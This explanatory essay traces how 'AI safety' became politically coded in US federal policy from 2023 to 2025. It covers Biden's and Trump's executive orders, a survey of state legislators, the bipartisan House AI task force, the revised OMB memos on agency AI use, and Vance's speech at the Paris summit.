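# How AI safety became politically coded in United States federal policy, 2023–2025

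## AI policy in Washington before it divided the parties

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether someone misuses an AI system to build a weapon or people lose control of the system. American federal officials have sometimes extended the term to bias and civil rights. In the autumn of 2023, politicians of both parties used the term. By the end of 2025, many officials and voters associated it with Democrats, and the second Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body.

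A word or cause is politically coded when listeners take it as a sign of belonging to one party, whatever its content. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, but an American who hears either term in a speech can usually guess the speaker's party. Because coding depends on the listener, a speaker can sound partisan without meaning to.

The words officials use, the functions the government performs, and the opinions politicians and voters hold can change separately, so each requires its own evidence. An agency may remove "safety" from its name and still test the same models for the same dangers, or keep the name and lose the staff who did the testing. Voters may want the tests under either name. Speeches and titles are evidence about words, while budgets, staff, contracts and legal duties are evidence about functions, and votes and polls are evidence about opinions.

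The political coding of "safety" also matters for anti-authoritarian AI work, which is research and advocacy to stop any government, company or faction from using AI to seize, entrench or abuse power. This work overlaps with AI safety when a single measure, such as outside testing of powerful models, serves both purposes.

### Orders, standards and purchases

Much of federal AI policy since 2019 has taken the form of executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A valid order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court undoes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Any later president can revoke it alone. A president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President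 Trump "Undo"?* An executive order also cannot provide its own funding.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and develops ways to measure whether a technology works as its makers intend. It describes itself as "a non-regulatory agency" and cannot fine a company, license a model or block a release. Its main product on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a guide offered "for voluntary use", and the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists it as non-binding. Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) reports that Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science office, urged Congress at a Senate hearing in May 2023 to require federal agencies to use the framework when they design, buy or run AI.

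Federal procurement gives a president more direct leverage over companies, because agencies can write conditions into contracts. A company that refuses them loses the government as a customer but can still sell to everyone else. A new president can also revoke conditions that rest on an executive order. George H. W. Bush, for example, ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the rule in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. An AI policy that rests only on executive orders can be reversed in the same way.

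### The caucuses and the first Trump orders

Both chambers of Congress had bipartisan AI caucuses by 2019. The Office of John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* announced the House caucus in 2017, with Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as chairs. The five other members it listed were all Democrats. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. Its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page lists ten Democrats and seven Republicans and credits the group with 15 bills that became law. One of them, the AI in Government Act, set rules for the government's own use of AI, in the caucus's words "to ensure its safety and trustworthiness". Olson thought the bipartisan arrangement would last, telling an interviewer before the 2020 election that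 "AI is way beyond elections and politics" (GovCIO Media, *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*).

The agreement between the two parties, though, was mostly that AI was promising and that Congress ought to understand it. Elon Musk had called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" in July 2017, and the House caucus set out to counter such warnings, as NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017) reported. Delaney said he was worried about jobs. The parties had no early consensus about catastrophic risk to abandon later.

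The first Trump administration used similar language. *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made American leadership in AI research a national policy and set five principles for it. One was to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", a deregulatory aim that included the word "safe". Another was to foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy. The order also gave NIST 180 days to plan the government's part in technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

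*Executive Order 13960*, which Trump signed in December 2020, required civilian agencies to follow nine principles when designing, buying or using AI. The fourth is headed "Safe, secure, and resilient". Agencies also had to test their systems regularly and be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any that performed in ways inconsistent with their intended use. They had to publish yearly inventories of how they used AI, and fix or retire any uses that violated the principles. The order mentions "civil rights" five times. Its scope was narrow, since it exempted defense and intelligence, AI inside ordinary commercial software, and research, and it affected private developers only as suppliers.

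Three years later, Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Republicans came to dislike the order, but Trump's 2020 order had already used the same words, with "safe" and "secure" heading one of its principles and "trustworthy" in its title. In a December 2022 statute, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a Democratic Congress also told the White House budget office to consider the principles of Trump's order when it wrote guidance for agencies.

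### What state legislators thought and did

Executive orders and press releases show that the parties used similar language about AI, but it is harder to establish whether legislators agreed on substance. The closest study, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026), covers the states, where most early AI regulation happened. It combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws from 2019 to 2022.

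The survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of only about 2%. People interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply, which would inflate the share who wanted action. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and the figures for Democrats are based on about 40 people. Nobody from California or Texas took part. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release and asked about topics such as policing, hiring, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but not about losing control of an AI system. It is evidence of legislators' views on regulating AI in general, and only indirectly of their views on "AI safety" in the sense that later divided Washington.

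With those cautions, the agreement was broad. Of the legislators who answered, 96% wanted AI carefully managed, and 65% thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 45% would have required companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again without a party gap. Disagreements appeared on the questions about who should act and against whom.

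| Share of state legislators, late 2021 to early 2022 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks of AI are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer government oversight without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: product and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
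| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing to build up the government's own AI expertise, a gap that chance alone would produce in roughly two samples out of a thousand. They were less supportive of admitting more high-skill immigrants in technical fields. They ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a source of advice for policymakers, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and academics. On questions of ethics or national security, however, the two parties were equally supportive of consulting academics.

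Jacobson and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which answers vary together, on the 91 legislators who answered all twelve core questions. The main dimension, which accounted for 53.9% of the variation, set innovation against ethics and regulation and was only weakly related to party. A second dimension, which accounted for 21%, was related to party. The weak role of party in the main dimension is somewhat at odds with the 29-point gap over formal regulation, and with only 91 respondents the result is tentative.

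### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, or features of an AI debate that set off party loyalties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders speak, and which policy area the debate falls into. They drew these from earlier research on policymaking, then looked for them in the survey and in legislative records from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

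A bill in Idaho shows how the definition of a problem can affect support for regulating software. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, sponsored a bill on pretrial risk assessment, the use of software to help judge whether an arrested person can safely go free before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents replied that racial bias in the tools did not exist, or that it was a theoretical worry compared with the plain unfairness of cash bail. Chaney then focused on transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to any factor and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature, which had a Republican supermajority, dropped the bias requirement, kept public access to the tools' documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

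Illinois's regulation of AI in hiring is an example of how the choice of policy tool can affect party support. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The bill drew no debate in its House committee. Under an amendment two years later, employers who let AI alone decide which applicants get an in-person interview would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it, since some legislators saw even reporting as a burden on small business. The move from notice to mandatory reporting was probably not the only reason for the opposition, because the amendment had also brought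 race into the debate.

Two Colorado bills drew very different supporters and opponents. In 2021, the legislature considered a bill on discrimination by algorithms that set insurance prices. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it, and no academic testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, the legislature considered limits on facial recognition in policing and schools. As written, this bill was tougher because it paused new purchases. Six academics testified, all in favor. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and the other from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Republicans split, and some of the loudest critics of the insurance bill voted for it.

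The facial recognition bill covered public schools as well as police surveillance, which made it partly an education bill. A bill about police surveillance alone would have been treated as criminal justice policy, where each party has had its position for decades. Each established policy area has its own experts, lobbyists and habits of thought, and advocates of a new issue look for the area where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping."

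These cases cannot show which trigger had the largest effect, because the two Colorado bills differed in witnesses, policy area and industry all at once. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, as they acknowledge, so their sample leaves out any bill that party conflict killed. The four triggers are better treated as possible causes to investigate than as measured ones.

Many early AI bills avoided a party fight, partly because neither party owned the issue and legislators had no cue from their leaders about which side to take. Divisions within business also helped. The American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail bonds and stand to lose if software sends more people home without bail, helped draft the Idaho law. Republican legislators who listened to industry heard requests for regulation. Clearview and other young AI firms had little lobbying experience. But some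 of the agreement was shallow and lasted only until someone proposed going further. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus." A Republican could vote for a notice requirement because it was light and implied that the state approved of the technology, while a Democrat could vote for the same text as a first step toward stronger rules.

Chinnu Parinandi, a guest on the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), found that party alignment helps shape which states adopt consumer protection laws on AI and which adopt economic development laws. But in February 2026, Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) listed AI rules among the issues on which state legislators of both parties were still working together.

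### The House task force of 2024

The last large bipartisan effort on AI policy in Washington began in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force on AI. Each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York on the left to Michael Cloud of Texas on the right. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties" (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*).

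The task force published its 273-page report, with 66 key findings and 85 recommendations, on December 17, 2024. All 24 members, including twelve House Republicans, signed a chapter on civil rights in which they asked developers to keep humans involved in significant decisions and agencies to guard against discriminatory results. Republican support for such a chapter would have been surprising a year later. The members also backed standards, research funding, better evaluation of AI systems and more technical staff in government.

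Where the parties' interests diverged, the members mostly deferred the choice. They set out several options on whether federal law should override state AI laws, including a temporary ban on state action, and recommended a study. They did not call for restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but left room for restrictions later. They held off on proposing copyright legislation while the courts were still considering the issue. By the state study's measure, the members agreed on the softer tools, and it is hard to know how much of that agreement would have survived a bill with penalties.

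The leaders' statements, both quoted in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), already differed in emphasis, though they did not contradict each other. Johnson spoke of keeping America in the lead in a "strategic arena". Jeffries also spoke of the technology's promise, and then of guardrails against "bad actors". But the report came out six weeks after the Republicans had won an election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and the members had written it for a Congress that would sit under a president committed to that repeal.

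## Executive Order 14110, from signature to revocation

Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force for just under fifteen months, from October 30, 2023, to January 20, 2025. It mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, with deadlines ranging from 30 to 540 days. It opened with eight principles. The first was that AI "must be safe and secure." The other seven covered innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

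### Reports on the largest models

Section 4 contained the order's direct duties on AI developers. These duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a large, general model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model might help non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or find and exploit software flaws for powerful cyberattacks. It might also evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", an example that put loss of control into a federal legal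 definition.

Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected the weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training it, so the order based its reporting thresholds on the amount of computation used in training until Commerce could write a better test. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. That was probably more than any developer had used for a model then on the market, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological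 sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location. The order counted a cluster if it sat in one data center, had fast internal networking, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for models, in about eleven and a half days. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would need about a month. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a more efficient developer can build an equally capable model with less of it, but officials can check it in advance.

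These were all reporting requirements. Section 4 did not create a license, set a minimum score for models, or let the government stop a release. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies only had to report whatever red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run none apparently had nothing to report.

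NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write that guidance. It also had to produce a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, another companion for secure software development, and benchmarks for judging whether a model could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Some of this work went to the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up inside NIST. The guidance was voluntary, as NIST's always is, but companies would have had to report the results of tests based on it.

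Other parts of section 4 had little to do with AI companies. Some firms make DNA to order, and a customer could request a sequence from a dangerous pathogen. Biden directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening such purchases, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it. On open-weight models, he asked only for a public consultation and a report, and the order mentioned both security risks and "substantial benefits to innovation."

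### Equity, civil rights and workers

Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", required the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law where AI was involved, and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The health department had to publish a plan for the algorithms that states use in public benefits, with analysis of whether those algorithms reached "equitable and just outcomes". The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring, and the housing department had to explain how fair housing law applied to tenant screening and online advertising.

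Section 6, on workers, required the Labor Department to study how existing programs could help people who lost their jobs to AI. The department also had to publish principles for employers on displacement, job quality and the monitoring of staff, after consulting unions and others. Biden's statement of policy went further than these assignments, promising workers "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining".

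The social provisions had less legal force than the rest of the order. They assigned work to agencies but only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. Section 7, on equity, set no rules for how developers trained models. It takes up a little over three pages in the government's printed edition, compared with about nine for section 4. A company building a large model would have noticed the reporting duty far more than the equity section.

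But the order grouped all of it under the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and did not define those words. Section 3 contains 33 definitions, but none for "safe", "trustworthy" or "equity". Several sentences combine the two agendas. The definition of red-teaming includes testing for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and an "AI safety program" for hospitals was to track clinical errors, including harm "through bias or discrimination".

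The passage most open to a charge of censorship is in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. Under it, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, was to recommend safeguards to agencies against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. These were only recommendations, and the same clause covers child sexual abuse material. Still, someone who distrusted the administration could reasonably ask which officials would decide what counted as misleading or inflammatory.

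*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces Biden's policy on government AI to 2014, when civil rights groups, academics and Obama's science office began to study how "big data" could harm people in housing, credit and employment. That work led to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a Biden White House paper of October 2022. The first of its five principles was "safe and effective systems" and the second was protection from algorithmic discrimination. People in this tradition saw testing whether a system works and testing whether it treats groups fairly as parts of the same job. Sorelle Friedler helped write the *Blueprint* and contributed to the OMB guidance that followed, so the paper is partly a participant's account. ChatGPT came out the month after the *Blueprint*, and by the time Biden signed his order he was also responding to newer fears about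 weapons and loss of control.

### A campaign target

Thirty-three days after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office. He made the pledge at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, where he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. This extended to AI an argument that Republicans had been making about social media, where they accused federal officials of pressing companies to remove lawful posts.

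A Senate Commerce Committee document accuses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks and infrastructure, of having censored social media, and warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats are now setting their sights" on AI. Congress created the agency with support from both parties, and the document tells members to remember what became of it when they consider new AI agencies. Unlike the usual objection about cost, this one is that officials who can decide whether a language model is safe can influence what it tells people, even if their agency was created for a sensible purpose.

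In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank did not mention weapons, red-team tests or loss of control, although its complaint about hindering innovation could apply to the order's reporting requirement.

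Later that month the dispute spread to a bill in Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, so that a new president could not abolish it without Congress. Its sponsors were Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills before the committee, including one that would have replaced the entire text of this bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

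The committee met on July 31. Cruz published his remarks under the title *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, which combines Republican complaints about regulators and about the large companies that might benefit from regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. Several of Cruz's amendments passed. One required the president to issue a directive forbidding federal agencies from adopting rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz was trying to undo the protections in Biden's order.

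The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee, which had a Democratic majority, then approved the amended bill by voice vote. A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, and Democrats may have expected to remove the amendment later. But the bill that came out of committee would have kept the government's testing body and banned its equity guidance. At that point Republican senators could still support federal work on AI safety once it was separated from the social policy. It is less clear how much of that work Cruz would have supported, because he had also tried to replace the bill.

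The last attack before the change of government came on December 18, 2024, the day after the House task force published its bipartisan report. The Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan of Ohio, issued an interim report titled *Censorship's Next Frontier*. It accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech, and urged Congress to keep the government out of private decisions about "misinformation" and "bias" in algorithms and training data and to avoid regulation that would give officials leverage over developers. The report described government concern with bias as a route to censorship, although Republicans on the task force had just signed a chapter asking agencies to guard against discriminatory AI.

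The evidence that officials had pressured AI companies was still incomplete. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Palantir, for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He wanted to learn "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with the companies. This is a fair subject for oversight, but the request suggests that the committee reached its December conclusion without the documents that would best have tested it.

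### Who politicized the issue

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform plank "an unsurprising response" to Biden's attempt to exert "so much unilateral authority over AI policy", according to the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*. He wrote that the order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action", and argued that Biden should have worked with Congress first.

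A plausible reason for this is that a statute usually needs votes from both parties, and members who voted for it have a reason to defend it. The opposing party has no such stake in an executive order, so its candidate can easily promise to revoke it.

The claim about derailed momentum is harder to support. The House task force began work almost four months after the order, and senators also introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act after it. As late as August 2024, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, promoted her part in a bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute. The committee passed another bill the same day, from John Thune of South Dakota, who became Senate majority leader a few months later. It would have required more transparency and accountability for what *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill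 in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), from his office, called "the highest-impact applications of AI". Neither bill became law, but most bills fail, so their failure alone cannot show that the order was the cause.

Biden's defenders answer that somebody had to act, because Congress had passed no law on the most powerful private models, and that the order continued a policy Trump himself had begun. The second point is true of part of the order. Section 10 made each agency's new chief AI officer responsible for duties under Trump's Executive Order 13960, which Biden never rescinded. Congress had also told OMB, in statutes of 2020 and 2022, to write guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB published a 26-page draft two days after Biden signed the order, so the work had clearly begun earlier, as Friedler and Selbst point out. But these precedents cover only the government's own use of AI. Nothing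 in Trump's first-term orders resembled the reporting duty for private developers, and his 2020 principles mentioned civil rights but not equity.

Trump's 2020 order also tests Thierer's account. It was as unilateral as Biden's, and Trump signed it after losing an election, yet Biden's administration carried it out and a Democratic Congress wrote its principles into law. Governing by executive order is therefore not enough to turn an AI policy into a party issue. Size may have mattered, since the 2020 order was short and applied only to agencies, while the order Thierer criticized ran to 110 pages and reached across the economy. Content may have mattered more. The platform's objection was to "Radical Leftwing ideas" and Cruz's amendment was about equity, and neither was about Biden bypassing Congress. Biden's order also appeared a year before a presidential election, and Trump attacked it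 before anyone could have known its effect on legislation. Most likely, Biden's method made the order easy to promise to repeal, and the equity provisions gave Republicans a reason their voters would recognize.

### The revocation and its limits

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 Biden actions and listed the AI order as item (ggg). A note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the revocation in one line. The same list included Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which had supplied the definition of "algorithmic discrimination" that OMB used in its AI guidance.

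The revocation immediately removed the basis for the reporting duty. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring companies to report regularly, but had not finalized it. Agencies no longer had to complete unfinished assignments. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could use it to demand the same reports.

Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions, but documents that agencies have already issued under it stay in effect until somebody withdraws them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation "did not address the agency actions taken under the order". By January 2025 those actions included NIST's companion guide on generative AI, two OMB memos on how agencies should use and buy AI, and a public inventory of more than 2,000 federal uses of it.

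Three days later, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", to deal with the actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order. It directed three of his advisers to review all of these actions and identify any that might stand in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The order gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and OMB 60 days to revise its two memos.

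The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The phrase "human flourishing" had appeared in the Republican platform. The order also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which Trump made a purchasing rule that July with Executive Order 14319. The word "safe" occurs once in the text, in the title of Biden's order. Trump described earlier policies as barriers but left the specific ones to be identified in the review. He did not denounce testing or deny that AI could be dangerous.

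### New rules for the government's own AI

OMB released its replacement memos on April 3, 2025, ten days late. The more important of the two governs how agencies use AI, for purposes as varied as estimating veterans' risk of suicide, answering questions from the public and detecting invasive bullfrogs. Both administrations issued binding instructions on this subject, so their policies can be compared unusually directly.

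Under Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum safeguards for AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. Under Trump, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) rescinded and replaced it. The table draws on the text of the 2025 memo and on Friedler and Selbst's comparison.

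| Requirement for agencies | Biden memo, March 2024 | Trump memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | Yes | Yes |
| Large agencies: set up an AI governance board | Yes | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Apply safeguards to certain uses | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, covering mostly the same uses |
| Test before deployment | Yes | Yes |
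| Assess impact, with an independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the system in use | Yes, with separate monitoring for discrimination | Yes, including for breaches of privacy and civil rights law |
| Train the people who operate it | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Take feedback from the public | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
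| Notify people whom a decision harms | Yes | Dropped |
| Let people opt out of AI decisions | Yes | Dropped, except in some pilot programs |
| Reduce harmful bias even where it is legal | Yes | Dropped |
| Allow waivers by the chief AI officer | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using AI that falls short | Yes, from December 1, 2024 | Yes, with 365 days to comply |

The 2025 text kept most of the structure of Biden's memo, including its strongest element, the rule that an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. It also kept the definition of AI and the exclusion of national security systems. Biden's memo had allowed waivers too, although National Law Review listed them among the key differences in the new memos. Under the 2025 text, an agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of its reasons.

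The deletions mostly affect individuals. If an agency denies someone a benefit on the advice of software, she can still appeal, but the memo no longer requires the agency to tell her that AI played a part, and people rarely appeal against something they do not know about. Friedler and Selbst interpret the loss of notice and opt-out as a shift away from personal rights and toward managing general risk, an approach they compare to the European Union's AI Act.

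The Biden memo told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination "or harmful bias, or that decrease equity". OMB's new memo, issued in April 2025, removed the words "equity" and "bias". It still tells agencies to look for violations of civil rights law and to plan for harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and it counts outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic as a source of risk. The protection this gives depends on what the government considers unlawful. Later that month, Trump issued Executive Order 14281 against disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it harms one group much more than others without good reason. Discrimination by software usually takes this form, because a model can reproduce a historical pattern without anyone intending it to. Agencies could therefore keep monitoring for discrimination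 but find much less to correct.

Some changes are hard to interpret. Trump's memo is about 9,700 words long, compared with 14,700 for Biden's, and a shorter text can lose detail without any change of purpose. Agencies were expected to show that AI was better suited to a task than the alternatives, and are now expected to compare it with "existing agency processes", which may or may not be a lower bar. OMB also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It removed election and voting infrastructure and a range of uses in education, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions, but kept the use of AI to block or hide protected speech. The inclusion of that use in Biden's memo fits poorly with the claim that his administration saw AI policy as a means of censorship.

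The later deadline may have had as much effect as any deletion. The Biden memo required agencies to comply by December 2024 or stop using noncompliant systems. The new memo gave them until April 2026 to document the minimum practices. It also directed them to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation", remove unnecessary requirements, and let officials at "the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a system. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists judged in 2026 that the new memo resembled Biden's guidance but followed a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

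The two memos set out what agencies must do. Comparing what agencies actually did would require evidence of how often they granted waivers, shut systems down or decided that a use was not high-impact. Friedler and Selbst themselves expect the looser wording on mitigation to help officials who would rather do little. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and so has some reason to find that its successor preserves it, but anyone can check the retained clauses.

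The law explains much of the continuity. Trump could revoke Biden's order, but the statutes of 2020 and 2022 still required OMB to issue guidance, address civil rights and consider the principles in Trump's own 2020 order. Agencies also need more specific instructions than a president's broad principles to make daily decisions, so a new administration that discarded the existing instructions would have had to write replacements. Some of the same people were also involved. Lynne Parker, who had urged Congress in 2023 to make agencies use NIST's framework, had worked on AI in the White House under both Trump and Biden, and she helped present the new memos as the science office's principal deputy director.

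Friedler and Selbst conclude that this way of governing federal AI has "avoided becoming a partisan battle so far". The old vocabulary also remained in use. Ten weeks after Trump revoked an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, OMB instructed agencies to deploy "trustworthy AI" and to favor systems that are "safe, secure, and resilient", a phrase from the principle Trump had signed in 2020.

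## The Paris summit of February 2025 and Vance's speech against "safety"

On February 11, 2025, during his first trip abroad in office, Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The speech did not bind any agency or redirect any funding, but it made a Republican complaint about Biden's order the stated position of the United States. Seven weeks later, OMB told agencies to favor "safe, secure, and resilient" systems.

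### The summits before Paris

Britain held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. It limited attendance to about 100 people from 30 countries. They discussed the most capable models, which might help attackers build biological weapons or break into computer networks and might one day be hard for people to control. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the aims as strengthening the science on these risks, giving companies a place to present their safety plans, and starting international cooperation. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued that work.

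Kamala Harris had spoken for the United States at the first summit, as she reminded reporters in *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By February 2025 she had lost a presidential election to Trump, so Americans who heard Vance mention that summit's title could also take it as a reference to her.

France had changed the theme before Vance arrived, renaming the event the AI Action Summit when it won the right to host the next full summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Groups that wanted to present new security threats or company safety plans had to do so in hotels around the city,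 RUSI reports, and a speaker at the opening told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* attributes the new mood to French ambition, the movement for open-source AI, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. These factors had little to do with American party politics.

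### Vance's arguments

Early in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety". His subject was "AI opportunity". He used the word "safety" four more times over the next fifteen minutes but never defined it.

Vance's main argument was that officials who meet to discuss a new technology tend to be too averse to risk, and that this habit is especially harmful with AI. He expected AI to bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine's, but said it would not happen if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He said the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

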